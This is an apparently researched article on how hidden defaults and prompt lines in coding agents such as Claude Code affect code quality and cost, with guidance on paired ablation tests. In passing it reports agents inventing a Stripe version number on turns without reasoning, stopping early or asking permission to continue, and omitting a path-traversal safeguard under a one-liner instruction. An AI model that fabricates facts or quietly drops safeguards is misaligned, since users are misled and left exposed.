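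The study has one task and one evaluator, and Mehta did not assign the conditions at random. It also compares high with xhigh on Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic had moved Opus 4.6 from high to medium. The result is a good reason to check the effort setting before adding tools, but it doesn't measure how much quality users lost from the 4 March change.

The full design prompt was a hidden default that Google's Antigravity agent adds to its sessions without showing it to the user. Mehta recovered the text and supplied it to Claude Code as a CLAUDE.md file. Ratings of the application's appearance rose from 3.0 to an average of 4.5 out of 5. For Opus 4.7 at high effort, corrective prompts per run also rose, from 0.67 to 1.50. Mehta's one-paragraph paraphrase improved the appearance just as much. In one run with the paraphrase, the agent traced a broken drag-and-drop feature to a decorative blur it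 had added.

Mehta warns that hidden prompts like this one can distort a comparison of two models run through different services, much as a forgotten plugin can.

### Reasoning that disappeared from the session

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that the reasons for an edit are available to the model on later turns. Resending that reasoning requires little new processing while the provider holds the conversation in a cache, a temporary store of text it has already processed. After an hour without activity, the cache has expired, and the provider must process the whole conversation again. In Cherny's extreme example, reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), a single message sent after an hour's pause in a 900,000-token session would consume a significant part of the user's allowance.

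Anthropic therefore decided to delete the older reasoning once, when a user came back to such a session, and then resume keeping the full history. Because of a bug in the 26 March release, once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared.

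Users noticed that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Their usage limits also ran out sooner. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because the shortened conversations no longer matched the cache.

Nobody chose this behaviour, so it was not a default objective. Anthropic had planned only a single deletion, which deliberately traded some of the model's record of its work for cheaper and faster resumed sessions. Anthropic does not mention announcing that plan in its account.

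Tests missed the bug because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to spot. One, run internally, involved message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, so even tests of the public release failed to reproduce it. Finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

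A user who captured only a short session would also have missed it. To find a fault like this, the user has to leave a session idle for over an hour, continue it for several turns, and check whether the later requests are missing reasoning blocks that earlier ones contained.

Higher usage can also come from a shorter cache lifetime. *Thinking Depth Regression* describes an analysis of 119,866 API calls in which Sean Swanson found that Claude Code had switched most of its caching from a one-hour to a five-minute lifetime between 6 and 8 March. An Anthropic employee called this ongoing optimisation. Storing text for an hour costs twice the normal input price, storing it for five minutes costs 1.25 times, and reading it back from either cache costs 0.1 times. For two requests in quick succession, the short cache costs 1.25 + 0.1 = 1.35 and the long one 2 + 0.1 = 2.1. If the developer spends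 ten minutes reading the first answer, the short cache expires and the text has to be stored again, which brings the total to 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5, while the long cache still costs 2.1. Which setting is cheaper therefore depends on how long the developer pauses between requests.

*Thinking Depth Regression* later attributed the cache misses to the deletion bug. The bug can't explain Swanson's finding, because the switch came almost three weeks earlier.

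### A limit on words that affected the code

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, which Anthropic says makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more output tokens. While preparing for the release, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

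Anthropic found no loss in weeks of internal testing and released the line to users on 16 April. During the investigation, it ran ablations with a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines of the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

The 3% figure is less precise than it looks because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, say how many others it ran, or say whether 3% means percentage points. If a company runs 20 independent evaluations of a harmless line, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Scores dropped for both models, which makes a false alarm less likely. Anthropic also writes that the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so it might cause less in a different prompt.

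Anthropic doesn't list any symptoms that users reported for this change in particular, or explain why shorter messages led to worse code. One possible reason is that the model builds on the text it writes between tool calls, which stays in the conversation. In 25 words, the model can note that the service runs four processes, but it can't compare three ways to count requests.

The limits may have saved little. Anthropic's internal builds already had the same ones, and Medina's *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis* reports that they cut output tokens by about 1.2%. The source code leaked before Opus 4.7 came out, and the limits might save more with a wordier model. Medina suggested that readers add similar limits to their own CLAUDE.md files, and anyone who did would have kept them after Anthropic withdrew its own.

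According to InfoQ, a Reddit user found that the brevity instructions were still in the system prompt after their announced withdrawal. But the user quotes the words "short and concise", which may come from a different instruction than the numerical limits. Capturing the system prompt could settle this. The same user wrote a hook to counter five bad habits and saw better results, which InfoQ takes as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. This is weak evidence because the hook addressed all five habits at once and there was no comparison without it.

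### What one developer's session logs recorded

On 2 April, three weeks before Anthropic published its findings, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page. *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* and much of the press credited her with the log analysis behind it. But *Thinking Depth Regression* credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, and the text appears under his account, benvanik, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). It states that Claude, the model under suspicion, wrote it from his data, although the main measures are simple counts.

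The data cover 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April, mostly from work on compilers and graphics drivers.

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
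| Visible self-corrections, per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

benvanik also estimated how much the model had been thinking. During early March the text of its reasoning disappeared from the logs, but each block still carried a signature, a long string of encrypted data. In 7,146 blocks with both text and signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. From the signatures, the median length of reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month, and then to 560 in the first days of March.

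A correlation that high means the length of the signature accounts for about 94% of the variation in the length of the text. Once the logs no longer contained the text, nobody could check that the relationship still held. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that the text the API returns is only a summary, and that the signature contains the encrypted original. If so, signatures may track the full reasoning better than the visible text did. The fall in late February doesn't depend on the estimate, because the logs still contained the text then.

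The comparison between periods is weaker than the volume of data suggests. In early March the developer went from running one to three sessions at once to running five, ten or more, across ten projects, so both the work and the supervision changed. The baseline sample is also small. The 6.2% in the table is 72 of roughly 1,160 edits, while each later period has over 14,000.

A widely repeated figure, an 80-fold rise in API requests from February to March, is probably wrong. The percentages for the first two weeks imply about 16,000 tool calls, but the logs record fewer than 1,600 requests for January and February together. That would be at least ten tool calls per request, so the count probably omits many requests.

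### What Anthropic confirmed and what remains open

benvanik's text argued that Anthropic had cut the model's thinking and that hiding the reasoning had made the cut invisible. Cherny answered that the hiding affected only the display and saved time by avoiding summaries. Users could turn the summaries back on with the setting `showThinkingSummaries`. He suggested that Claude, reading logs without any reasoning in them, may have concluded that the model had not reasoned. This is a fair objection to conclusions drawn from missing text, but it doesn't account for the shorter reasoning in late February.

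For that period Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides on each turn how long to think instead of using a fixed budget. It became the default on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6. The timing fits, since reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 in the week after. The drop came more than two weeks before the first of the three changes in Anthropic's account, so none of them can have caused it. But the model changed along with the thinking mode, so it's impossible to separate their effects using the logs.

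Cherny then examined five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had all run at high effort. Posting as bcherny, he reported that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number for the payment service Stripe, and had been correct on turns with deep reasoning. He suggested setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_ADAPTIVE_THINKING=1` to force a fixed reasoning budget. One user replied that this made a huge difference, while another still got poor results.

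The April account doesn't mention adaptive thinking. *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the deletion bug may have been responsible after all. That explanation doesn't fit well, because the bug deleted reasoning the model had already produced, and Cherny had found turns on which it produced none. Anthropic may have ruled out its early suspicion, or it may have left it out of the account.

Anthropic confirmed that the complaints had real causes, that it had lowered the default effort, and that some sessions had lost their reasoning. It denied ever degrading its models on purpose. LeadDev quotes a software executive who pointed out that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

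Anthropic did not name the instructions to keep code simple as a cause. In the logs, Claude's use of the word "simplest" rose from 2.7 to 6.3 per 1,000 tool calls by late March. That rise may not show that the instructions were a cause, because Claude Code's prompt at the time told the model to try the simplest approach first, and the model could have been repeating the word. Nobody has published a test that removed only that line.

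### Warning signs in one's own logs

Claude Code's saved conversations include the agent's tool calls, so a short script can count most of the signs below. The script should calculate rates rather than totals, separately for each project, and store them with the agent's version, the model and the effort level.

- Fewer file reads per edit. In benvanik's logs the weekly figure ranged from 5.2 to 21.8 even in the good period, so one low week means little.
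- More edits to existing files that the agent has not read in that session. This is easier to interpret than the ratio, because an agent has few good reasons to do it.
- More interruptions and corrective prompts per 1,000 tool calls. A new project or a less patient user can also raise this figure.
- Stopping early or asking permission to continue. benvanik's hook caught 173 such messages in 17 days, after none before 8 March. He built its list of phrases from incidents he had already seen, so the contrast is partly a product of the method.
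- More turns with no reasoning, or much shorter signatures, at the same effort level.
- Higher token use for similar work, especially after a long pause, which points to caching or deleted context.
- An unexpected model name in a subagent's requests. InfoQ relays complaints that Claude Code hands more tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, than users expect, and that only verbose logging reveals it.

Counts of telltale words need particular care. The 642% rise in "simplest" that benvanik reports is in the developer's own prompts, though *Thinking Depth Regression* attributes it to the model. The word totals imply a rise from about 4 uses to about 19.

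## How to measure what a default does

Session logs can show that an agent's work has changed, but they rarely show which instruction changed it. To find out, a tester can run a paired test, running the same tasks with and without one change and comparing the two results for each task. The change can be the removal of an instruction (an ablation), as in the tests that led Anthropic to withdraw its word limits.

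The comparison goes task by task because results usually differ far more between tasks than they do with and without an instruction. Suppose three tasks take 20, 100 and 500 lines without an instruction and 18, 90 and 450 with it. The averages are 207 and 186 lines, a gap that a slightly different choice of tasks could easily produce. Comparing the two results for each task shows that the line count fell by 10% every time.

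### The procedure

1. **Fix the model, the agent's version and the reasoning effort.** Effort alone can swamp the effect of an instruction. In one developer's figures, posted as *Should coding-agent benchmarks report task shape, not only aggregate Pass@1?*, going from high effort to the maximum raised the cost per task from $3.47 to $8.39 and the pass rate from 69.4% to 72.7%. Every run should start from the same copy of the project in a fresh container. Alternating between the two arms guards against changes on the provider's servers partway through.
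2. **Change one instruction.** The box2d comparison applied eleven patches together, so it couldn't credit any one of them. Duplicated instructions need extra care. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines with no preference for brevity, and 60 if that preference appears in the system prompt, in a tool description or in both. Removing either copy changes nothing, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the preference has no effect. A further arm without both copies would reveal it.
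3. **Choose tasks that leave room for the default to act.** A bug with one obvious fix will produce the same code in both arms. The rate-limiting request is a better task because several solutions satisfy its wording. A few tasks with little room are still useful, since a large difference there suggests a fault in the test.
4. **Confirm in each run whether the text reached the model.** A phrase from the instruction should appear in the saved requests of every run in one arm and no run in the other. This check would have exposed the hook in Ponytail's baseline.
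5. **Repeat the runs, but count tasks.** The maintainer of a tool called Tura compared Ponytail with another plugin using two runs per arm, and declined to treat the result as a causal estimate. A reply in *What should count as evidence for a token-saving agent tool?* agreed that percentages from two runs each reveal nothing. More runs reduce the noise within a task, but three runs of 20 tasks are still 20 tasks, not 60. The tester should take the median for each task and arm, then compare the medians.
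6. **Choose the measures in advance.** False alarms add up across measures as they do across evaluations, to a 30% chance of at least one for seven independent measures at the 5% threshold. One measure should therefore be the main one, and the tester should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

Keeping everything a run produces is useful because a strange number often makes sense only after someone reads the transcript. Ruby on Rails (2026) published 792 agent runs this way, each in its own folder with the full transcript, the agent's changes, the hidden test results, and the tokens, cost and time.

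### What to measure besides lines of code

A line count doesn't distinguish needed code from surplus code, as the rate-limiting example showed, and it can also be inaccurate. On seven tasks in its test of Ponytail, JetBrains recorded no lines for the agent without the plugin and 51 to 230 lines with it. The transcripts showed that the agent without the plugin had usually passed its code straight to the Python interpreter, leaving no file to count. JetBrains also counted a line again each time the agent rewrote it, so its figures measure how much code the agent wrote rather than the length of the finished program.

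Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, catch solutions that do too little. Grab, a ride-hailing company, has agents add default ride insurance to an artificial project. The change has to handle repeated and simultaneous requests, cancellations and older data, and passing the visible tests isn't enough. For the rate limiter, a hidden test could start four processes, send 400 requests from one client and expect 100 to succeed. The project's configuration should show that it runs four processes, because otherwise the agent would have to guess.

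To check security, the tester needs to attack the finished program, for example with an expired login token or a file name that leads outside the upload folder. An ordinary test of logging in or uploading a file would pass even if the program didn't guard against these attacks. The tester should also compare the lockfiles, because a program can become shorter by adding a package that brings in 49 others.

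Another useful measure is how easily the code can be extended. Snorkel AI argues that a benchmark with a single frozen task gives a noisy signal, because a viable fix can alter how a developer must make the next change. A tester can give each finished rate limiter to a new session and ask for a higher limit for paying customers. The sessions should have identical instructions, so only the inherited code differs. The tester can then record whether the change works, how many files it touches and what it costs. This is a fair test of short code, since its advocates expect it to be easier to change.

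Reviewers can judge qualities that tests miss. In Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a solution passes only if it meets every "blocker" criterion, one that a project's maintainer would reject the code for failing. A tester who writes down a few such criteria before reading any code is less likely to excuse a fault in the version they prefer.

Cost should be measured per verified completed task, as the Tura maintainer proposes in *Why “90% fewer tokens” did not mean 90% lower coding-agent cost*. If an agent costs $1.00 per run and succeeds 80% of the time, each success costs $1.25. If an instruction cuts the cost to $0.90 per run but lowers the success rate to 70%, each success costs $1.29. The same post reports that model output made up 0.38% of the tokens in 140 Codex runs, while cached input made up 96.46%. An instruction that halves the amount of code written may therefore hardly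 change the total token count.

### How the first baseline inflated Ponytail's result

The original Ponytail benchmark sent five short requests to three Claude models, with and without the rules, and counted the lines of code in each answer. According to Ponytail's *Benchmark*, the rules cut code by 80–94%. For Haiku, the smallest model, the total for the five requests fell from 518 lines to 39.

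Colin Eberhardt, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Scott Logic, reran the test on Haiku and read the answers. Without the rules, the model often offered several alternative solutions, and the benchmark counted all of them. He then added short instructions to the baseline:

| Instructions | Average lines |
|---|---|
| None | 108 |
| Give one example, with no commentary or usage examples | 16 |
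| One example, and follow YAGNI principles | 10.4 |
| Ponytail | 8.25 |
| One example, YAGNI principles and one-liner solutions | 6.9 |

Ponytail cuts the code by 92% compared with the original baseline, but by 48% compared with the baseline that gives one answer. Most of the original gap came from the format of the answers, not from how the model designs software. A coding agent edits files instead of listing options, so its users would not see that part of the saving.

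The 6.9 shows that a sentence or two can have much the same effect as about 100 lines of rules, at least on this test. It doesn't show that the short prompt is better than Ponytail, because the difference is 1.35 lines on a handful of tiny tasks with one model.

The test was also poor at detecting solutions that were too short. One of the five requests was to add rate limiting to a FastAPI endpoint "so users can't spam it". The benchmark searched the answer for suitable keywords and structure but never ran the code, so a counter that fails when the app runs in four processes could pass.

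### The rebuilt benchmark and the lost safeguard

After this criticism, the project's developers replaced the test with real Claude Code sessions in a project that uses FastAPI and React. They gave the agent twelve feature requests, ran each four times with Haiku 4.5 and counted the lines added to the project. They also withdrew the claim of 80–94% as an average, and InfoQ quotes Eberhardt as "really happy" with their response. A copy of the June README for Ponytail gives the results relative to the same agent without the rules:

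| | Code | Tokens | Cost | Time | Safety checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponytail | −54% | −22% | −20% | −27% | 100% |
| Prompt asking for YAGNI and one-liners | −33% | −14% | −21% | −30% | 95% |
| Caveman, a skill for terse prose | −20% | +7% | +3% | +2% | 100% |

The short prompt and Ponytail both improved every measure, although the README claims that only Ponytail did. The short prompt saved slightly more money and time, but Ponytail reduced the amount of code more. Much of that advantage came from requests such as the date picker, which fell from 404 lines to 23, while code that was already minimal barely changed.

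The safety column covers 20 adversarial checks. *A deep dive into Ponytail* explains that the short prompt failed one of them, for path traversal, an attack that uses a file name such as `../../passwords.txt` to reach outside the permitted folder. The agent without the rules passed all 20, so a bare demand for one-liners can make the agent leave out a safeguard it would otherwise have written. One failure is too few to show how often this happens. Nor do 20 passes establish that Ponytail is safe, because even if the checks were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 17% would be compatible with no failures.

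### Eighty tasks that Ponytail's developers did not choose

JetBrains then tested Ponytail on SkillsBench, a set of tasks mostly in data processing, analysis and repair. The test used Claude Code 2.1.201 with Sonnet 5 at medium effort, and automatic checks graded each result from 0 to 1. The whole evaluation cost $246.09 and took 251 paid runs, too few to run each of the 80 main tasks more than once per arm.

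The typical task needed 15.4% less code with Ponytail, and the total fell from 10,205 lines to 8,756. The p-value was 0.088, meaning a difference at least this large would appear in about 9% of such tests if the plugin had no effect. The result suggests a reduction but does not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence on cost is stronger. The typical task cost 10.3% less with Ponytail, with a p-value of 0.004, which is below the threshold of 0.007 after correcting for seven measures (0.05/7). Ponytail was cheaper on 46 tasks and more expensive on 34. Those counts alone would give a p-value of about 0.22. JetBrains used the Wilcoxon test, which also uses the size of each difference, so the result depends on the savings being larger than the increases. The interval for the median saving just touches zero, and JetBrains would not promise anyone a 10% saving.

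With the rules, the agent left out some code that was clearly unnecessary. In one task, it exported a three-dimensional scene to a file and received full marks both with and without the rules. It used ten statements to rotate the scene and write the file without the rules, but only five with them, because it rotated the existing object instead of building another one around it.

JetBrains also found a 31% reduction on the tasks where the baseline had written the most code, and no typical change where it had written almost none. This fits the June results, but grouping tasks by the baseline's own output can produce this pattern even when the agents don't differ. If two identical agents each write either 100 or 200 lines for a task at random, and a tester selects the tasks on which the first agent wrote 200, the second will average 150 on them and appear to write 25% less code. JetBrains acknowledges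 the problem. Using a separate set of baseline runs to sort the tasks would avoid it.

An earlier trial on ten of the tasks had given very different results. With Ponytail, the agent wrote 3% less code, cost 9.6% more to run, and its average score fell from 0.51 to 0.31. In a sample that small, two tasks going from full marks to zero would explain the whole fall. If JetBrains had stopped there, it would have warned readers that Ponytail raised costs and made the agent's work much worse.

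### Why nine worse and six better does not mean equal quality

In the full test, 9 tasks scored worse with Ponytail, 6 scored better and 65 scored the same. The sign test ignores the ties and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each of the 15 changed tasks were equally likely to go either way. The chance of nine or more tasks scoring worse is the same as the chance of nine or more heads in 15 coin tosses, which is 9,949/32,768, or 0.304. Doubling it to include equally uneven results in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.61.

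A p-value this high means that the test found no clear difference, though there may still be one. With 15 changed tasks, p would fall below 0.05 only if the split were at least 12 to 3. A rough 95% interval for the share of tasks that got worse minus the share that got better runs from −6 to +13 percentage points. The data are therefore consistent with a modest improvement, no effect, or a net loss on about one task in eight.

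JetBrains estimates that a test for a five-point change in the pass rate would need several hundred pairs to have an 80% chance of success, given a baseline pass rate of about 40%. The reason is that a real effect grows faster than the noise as tasks are added. In 80 tasks, a five-point loss means four more tasks getting worse than better. Chance alone typically moves that difference by about √15, or 3.9 tasks, so the loss would be lost in the noise. To be detectable 80% of the time at the 5% threshold, it has to be about 2.8 times the noise. If 15 in every 80 tasks change, as they did here, the number of pairs n must satisfy

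0.05n ≥ 2.8 × √(0.1875n)

which gives n ≥ 588. This is a rough figure, since some of the 15 changes were in partial credit. Without pairing, the same test would need around 1,500 tasks in each arm.

At JetBrains' average of $0.98 per run, 588 pairs of runs would cost about $1,150. Finding enough tasks would be harder, because each needs a reliable automatic check and SkillsBench has only 87. To claim that quality is unharmed, the tester must also state in advance the largest loss they would accept and show that the interval excludes it.

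### What judges and hidden checks found

Automatic checks only measure what someone thought to check. *Does writing less code cost you quality?* had two judges compare programs that Claude Opus 4.8 built for 12 tasks, with and without Ponytail. The folders were labelled A and B so the judges didn't know which was which. With Ponytail, the agent wrote about half as much code, and the programs scored about one point lower out of ten. Readability was almost equal, and the largest losses were in robustness and readiness for production. Missed edge cases did the most harm in tasks involving data or command-line tools.

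Neutral labels can't hide a program's length, so a judge who associates long code with careful work could still favour the baseline. The 24 judgments also cover only 12 pairs. Still, the losses are where one would expect a preference for short code to do harm, and someone can check that the programs missed those edge cases.

The Ponytail project's current figures come from a larger October 2026 benchmark, which used version 5 of the rules. Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, worked on 39 tasks five times each, with and without the plugin (Ponytail, 2026). Eighteen tasks had hidden checks for correctness and safety. The README reports 53% less code, 41% less time and a 26% lower cost with the plugin.

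These averages are difficult to compare with earlier ones because the project changed its method. The October figures are geometric means, which multiply the tasks' ratios together and take the corresponding root. Suppose a date picker falls from 404 lines to 23 and two other tasks stay at 20. The median reduction is 0%, the mean is 31%, the geometric mean is 62% and the reduction in total lines is 86%, and all four figures are correct. The reported token saving rose from 22% in June to 45% in October, but the June figure combined input, cached text and output, while the October figure covers only output.

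The October quality results are encouraging. With Ponytail, 98% of risky logic came with a test, compared with 68% without it, and the agent's own tests caught 66% of deliberately inserted bugs, up from 46%. But the rules include an instruction to write a small test wherever there is logic, so the gain probably comes from that instruction and not from the preference for short code. Ablating the testing rule would separate the two effects. According to dietrichgebert's package page, all 30 runs of six security tasks also passed, including those on rate limiting, but five runs of each task are much less informative than 30 different attacks would be.

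### What the tests support

| Test | Model | Tasks | Code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponytail, June, rebuilt | Haiku 4.5 | 12 | −54% | −20% |
| JetBrains | Sonnet 5 | 80 | −15.4% | −10.3% |
| Blind-judged comparison | Opus 4.8 | 12 | about −50% | about −50%, generation only |
| Ponytail, October | Opus 5.5 | 39 | −53% | −26% |

Instructing an agent to write minimal code reduces how much it writes, apparently mainly where it would otherwise build too much. Differences between tasks explain the spread in the table at least as well as differences between models. JetBrains' tasks included few of the interface features that produced the largest cuts, so its 15% is a conservative estimate for a team that builds web pages and perhaps a reasonable one for a team that processes data.

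Ponytail is likely to lower cost with recent Claude models, but it may not with others. According to the June README, cost can rise on GPT-5.5 because the model uses tokens reasoning about the rules. In their notes on the first benchmark, the developers also reported a test with real agent sessions in which Ponytail increased tool calls and cost on some tasks.

The tests don't show that shorter code is as good. JetBrains had too few tasks to tell, the blind judges found a loss of quality, and the favourable safety results come from the project itself. It seems sensible to pair a rule to write less with explicit protection for validation and security, as Ponytail does, and to test edge cases separately. The tests also covered rules that someone added to an agent, so they don't measure the effect of a sentence that Anthropic or OpenAI put in the system prompt. Measuring that requires an ablation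 of the sentence.

### A version for one developer

A developer can run a useful test with six tasks from their own project's history, ideally changes that later needed a fix. The original request becomes the task, the bug found later becomes the hidden requirement, and the next feature built on that code becomes the later change request. The agent should get a copy of the project from before the change, without the later history, so it can't look up the answer.

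With three runs per task in each arm, the test takes 36 runs. That would cost about $35 at JetBrains' average, or over $100 if the tasks are large enough to cost $3 per run. Before starting, the developer should write down one main measure, such as how many runs meet the hidden requirement. A script can then name the result folders at random so that the developer reviews the code without knowing which arm produced it. With only 36 results, the developer can read every change, which will often be more informative than the totals.

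A two-sided sign test can reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05 only with six or more tasks. If all six change in the same direction, p is 2 × 0.5⁶, or 0.031, while five out of five gives 0.063. With six tasks, the test will miss many real effects. If an instruction shortens the code on 80% of tasks, the chance that it does so on all six is 26%.

Rare failures are harder still to catch. If a default breaks one run in 20, the 18 runs with that default have a 40% chance of showing no failure, assuming the runs are independent. A clean result is therefore a poor reason to trust the default with payments or logins. The result also applies only to the model and instructions in the test, so the developer should keep the six tasks and rerun them after a major update.

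## How to state an objective that replaces the default

The least intrusive way to override a default objective is to state a different one. The user leaves the maker's instructions unchanged and says what the solution is for and which qualities matter most when they conflict. This statement belongs in the request if it applies to one task, and in the context file if it applies to the whole project.

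Stating the purpose helps the agent handle trade-offs the user didn't foresee. In the rate-limiting example, the developer might explain that an outside service charges for every request. The agent then has a reason to treat 400 requests instead of 100 as a serious fault. If the limit only exists to slow down abusive clients, the same excess may be acceptable.

### A request that the short counter fails

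The original request was "add rate limiting to my API, 100 requests a minute". This version mentions the four processes and says how to recognise a finished solution:

> Limit each client to 100 requests a minute across all four server processes together. Each request costs us money at an outside service. If these goals conflict, prioritize them in this order: (1) the shared limit is exact while all four processes are running, (2) the solution uses services we already run, and (3) the change is as small as possible. Write two tests that start all four processes. In the first, one client sends 100 requests to each process at the same time, and exactly 100 of the 400 succeed. In the second, one client sends 100 requests to a single process, and all of them succeed. Ask me before you change either test.

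The maker's prompt may still favour short code, and so does the third goal. But the agent now has to find the shortest code that passes both tests, which rules out any counter that each process keeps for itself:

| Solution | 100 requests to each process | 100 requests to one process |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 100 in each process | 400 succeed, fails | 100 succeed, passes |
| Limit of 25 in each process | 100 succeed, passes | 25 succeed, fails |
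| Shared counter | 100 succeed, passes | 100 succeed, passes |

The second test is there because an agent could pass the first by dividing the limit by four. If all of a client's traffic then reached one process, the client would lose three quarters of its allowance.

The first test needs to send its requests at the same time and finish within one counting period. If the requests arrive one after another, the test can miss a bug where two processes both read a shared count of 99 and each allow one more request. If the minute ends partway through the test, a correct counter that resets every minute can let up to 200 requests succeed, and the agent may then rewrite code that was already right.

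An ordered list of goals lets the agent give up any amount of a lower goal for a higher one. If enforcing an exact limit took 2,000 lines of code, the developer would probably want to reconsider that requirement. The developer can cover that case by adding "ask me first if this takes more than about 150 lines".

A shorter text is enough for the context file: "The API runs as four processes. Counters, sessions and locks must work across all of them, even if that takes more code." Anthropic advises filling most of a CLAUDE.md file with such "gotchas" and leaving out what Claude can see from the code.

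### Why "be thorough" is weaker

The instruction "be thorough" calls for more work but doesn't specify which work or when to stop. An agent could follow it by validating every input, logging every refusal and writing ten tests, and still count requests separately in each process.

*Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) compared two ways of asking for more effort. Claude Sonnet 4 worked on six debugging tasks and three code reviews from one production system of about 3,000 lines. One set of instructions told it to "Exhaust ALL options" and threatened to replace it. The other expressed trust in the agent and included a five-step debugging method. A third condition used neither set of instructions. The table shows averages over five runs of all nine tasks. A hidden fault is one that the task description did not mention.

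| Instructions | Investigation steps | Hidden faults found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 38.6 |
| Fear-based | 30.8 | 42.4 |
| Trust-based | 48.0 | 48.2 |

The trust-based instructions led to 25% more hidden faults than no instructions (p = 0.016). In an earlier comparison with one run per condition, the counts were 51 with trust and 32 without instructions. WUJI concludes that fear has no significant effect, but its test compared only five pairs of runs, and a two-sided Wilcoxon test needs at least six to reach p < 0.05. The difference in hidden faults between trust and fear was not significant either (p = 0.249).

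WUJI also created the trust-based method, chose the tasks and classified the faults. The counts in the earlier comparison are inconsistent, since the 51 hidden faults exceed the 33 faults reported in total. Even if the effect is real, it may come from the debugging method rather than the trust. That would fit the advice to give an agent a procedure or a test instead of urging it to try harder, but one small study by the method's creator is weak support.

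Asking for completeness did not reliably help in a larger study either. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested five system prompts on 460 programming problems, half in Java and half in Python. Each prompt added a rule to the one before, and the longest included an instruction to handle "sufficient edge cases to pass all potential unit tests". The study covered 360 combinations of model, prompt and settings, using gpt-oss-20b and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

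When the prompt contained no worked examples and the model always chose its most likely output, the only significant difference between the shortest and longest prompts was in Java, where the smallest Qwen model's solve rate fell from 32.6% to 26.5%. The other differences went in both directions. In Python, gpt-oss-20b fell from 20.9% to 17.0%, while the middle-sized Qwen model rose from 19.6% to 22.6%.

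Longer prompts did help in Java when the request also included three fixed examples. The largest Qwen model solved 7.0% with the shortest prompt and 27.8% with the longest. But it had solved 37.4% with the shortest prompt and no examples, so the extra rules made up for only part of the drop caused by the examples. These are small or older models writing single functions, and the results may not carry over to a current agent working on a whole project.

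### What context files change

Context files are the usual place for standing objectives, but controlled studies have found that these files have little effect on whether agents complete their tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no context files, and on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted each task once under each condition, and hidden tests determined whether it succeeded.

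Files that the agents generated for themselves lowered the success rate slightly, by 0.5% in the popular projects and 2% in the others, and raised the cost by 20% and 23%. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average. None of these changes in success was statistically significant. The developers' files also made the work more expensive:

| Agent and model | Cost per task without the file | With the developers' file | Change |
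|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.30 | +13% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.54 | +42% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.19 | +6% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | +15% |

The study's text gives the increase as "at most 19%", but 19% is the average of the four. The 42% for GPT-5.2 is imprecise because its costs have wide error margins.

The agents did follow the files. They used the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the cost. A context file can therefore change how an agent works without making it more likely to solve the problem.

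*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 plus two more. Each agent ran each task three times without a context file, three times with the full text of AGENTS.md and three times with a hint to consult wiki pages. Claude Code succeeded in 24 of 45 runs without the file and 25 of 45 with it. Codex succeeded in 30 of 51 runs without it and 29 of 51 with it. With so few tasks, the study would have detected a difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time.

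Khatri read the runs that had narrowly failed and found mistakes in the code, such as a bug in an otherwise complete optimisation. A context file could hardly have prevented those. But one project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per run instead of 3.67, and the average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. With only five tasks, the difference could be due to chance. Khatri also cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files reduced running time and output, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found that costs increased.

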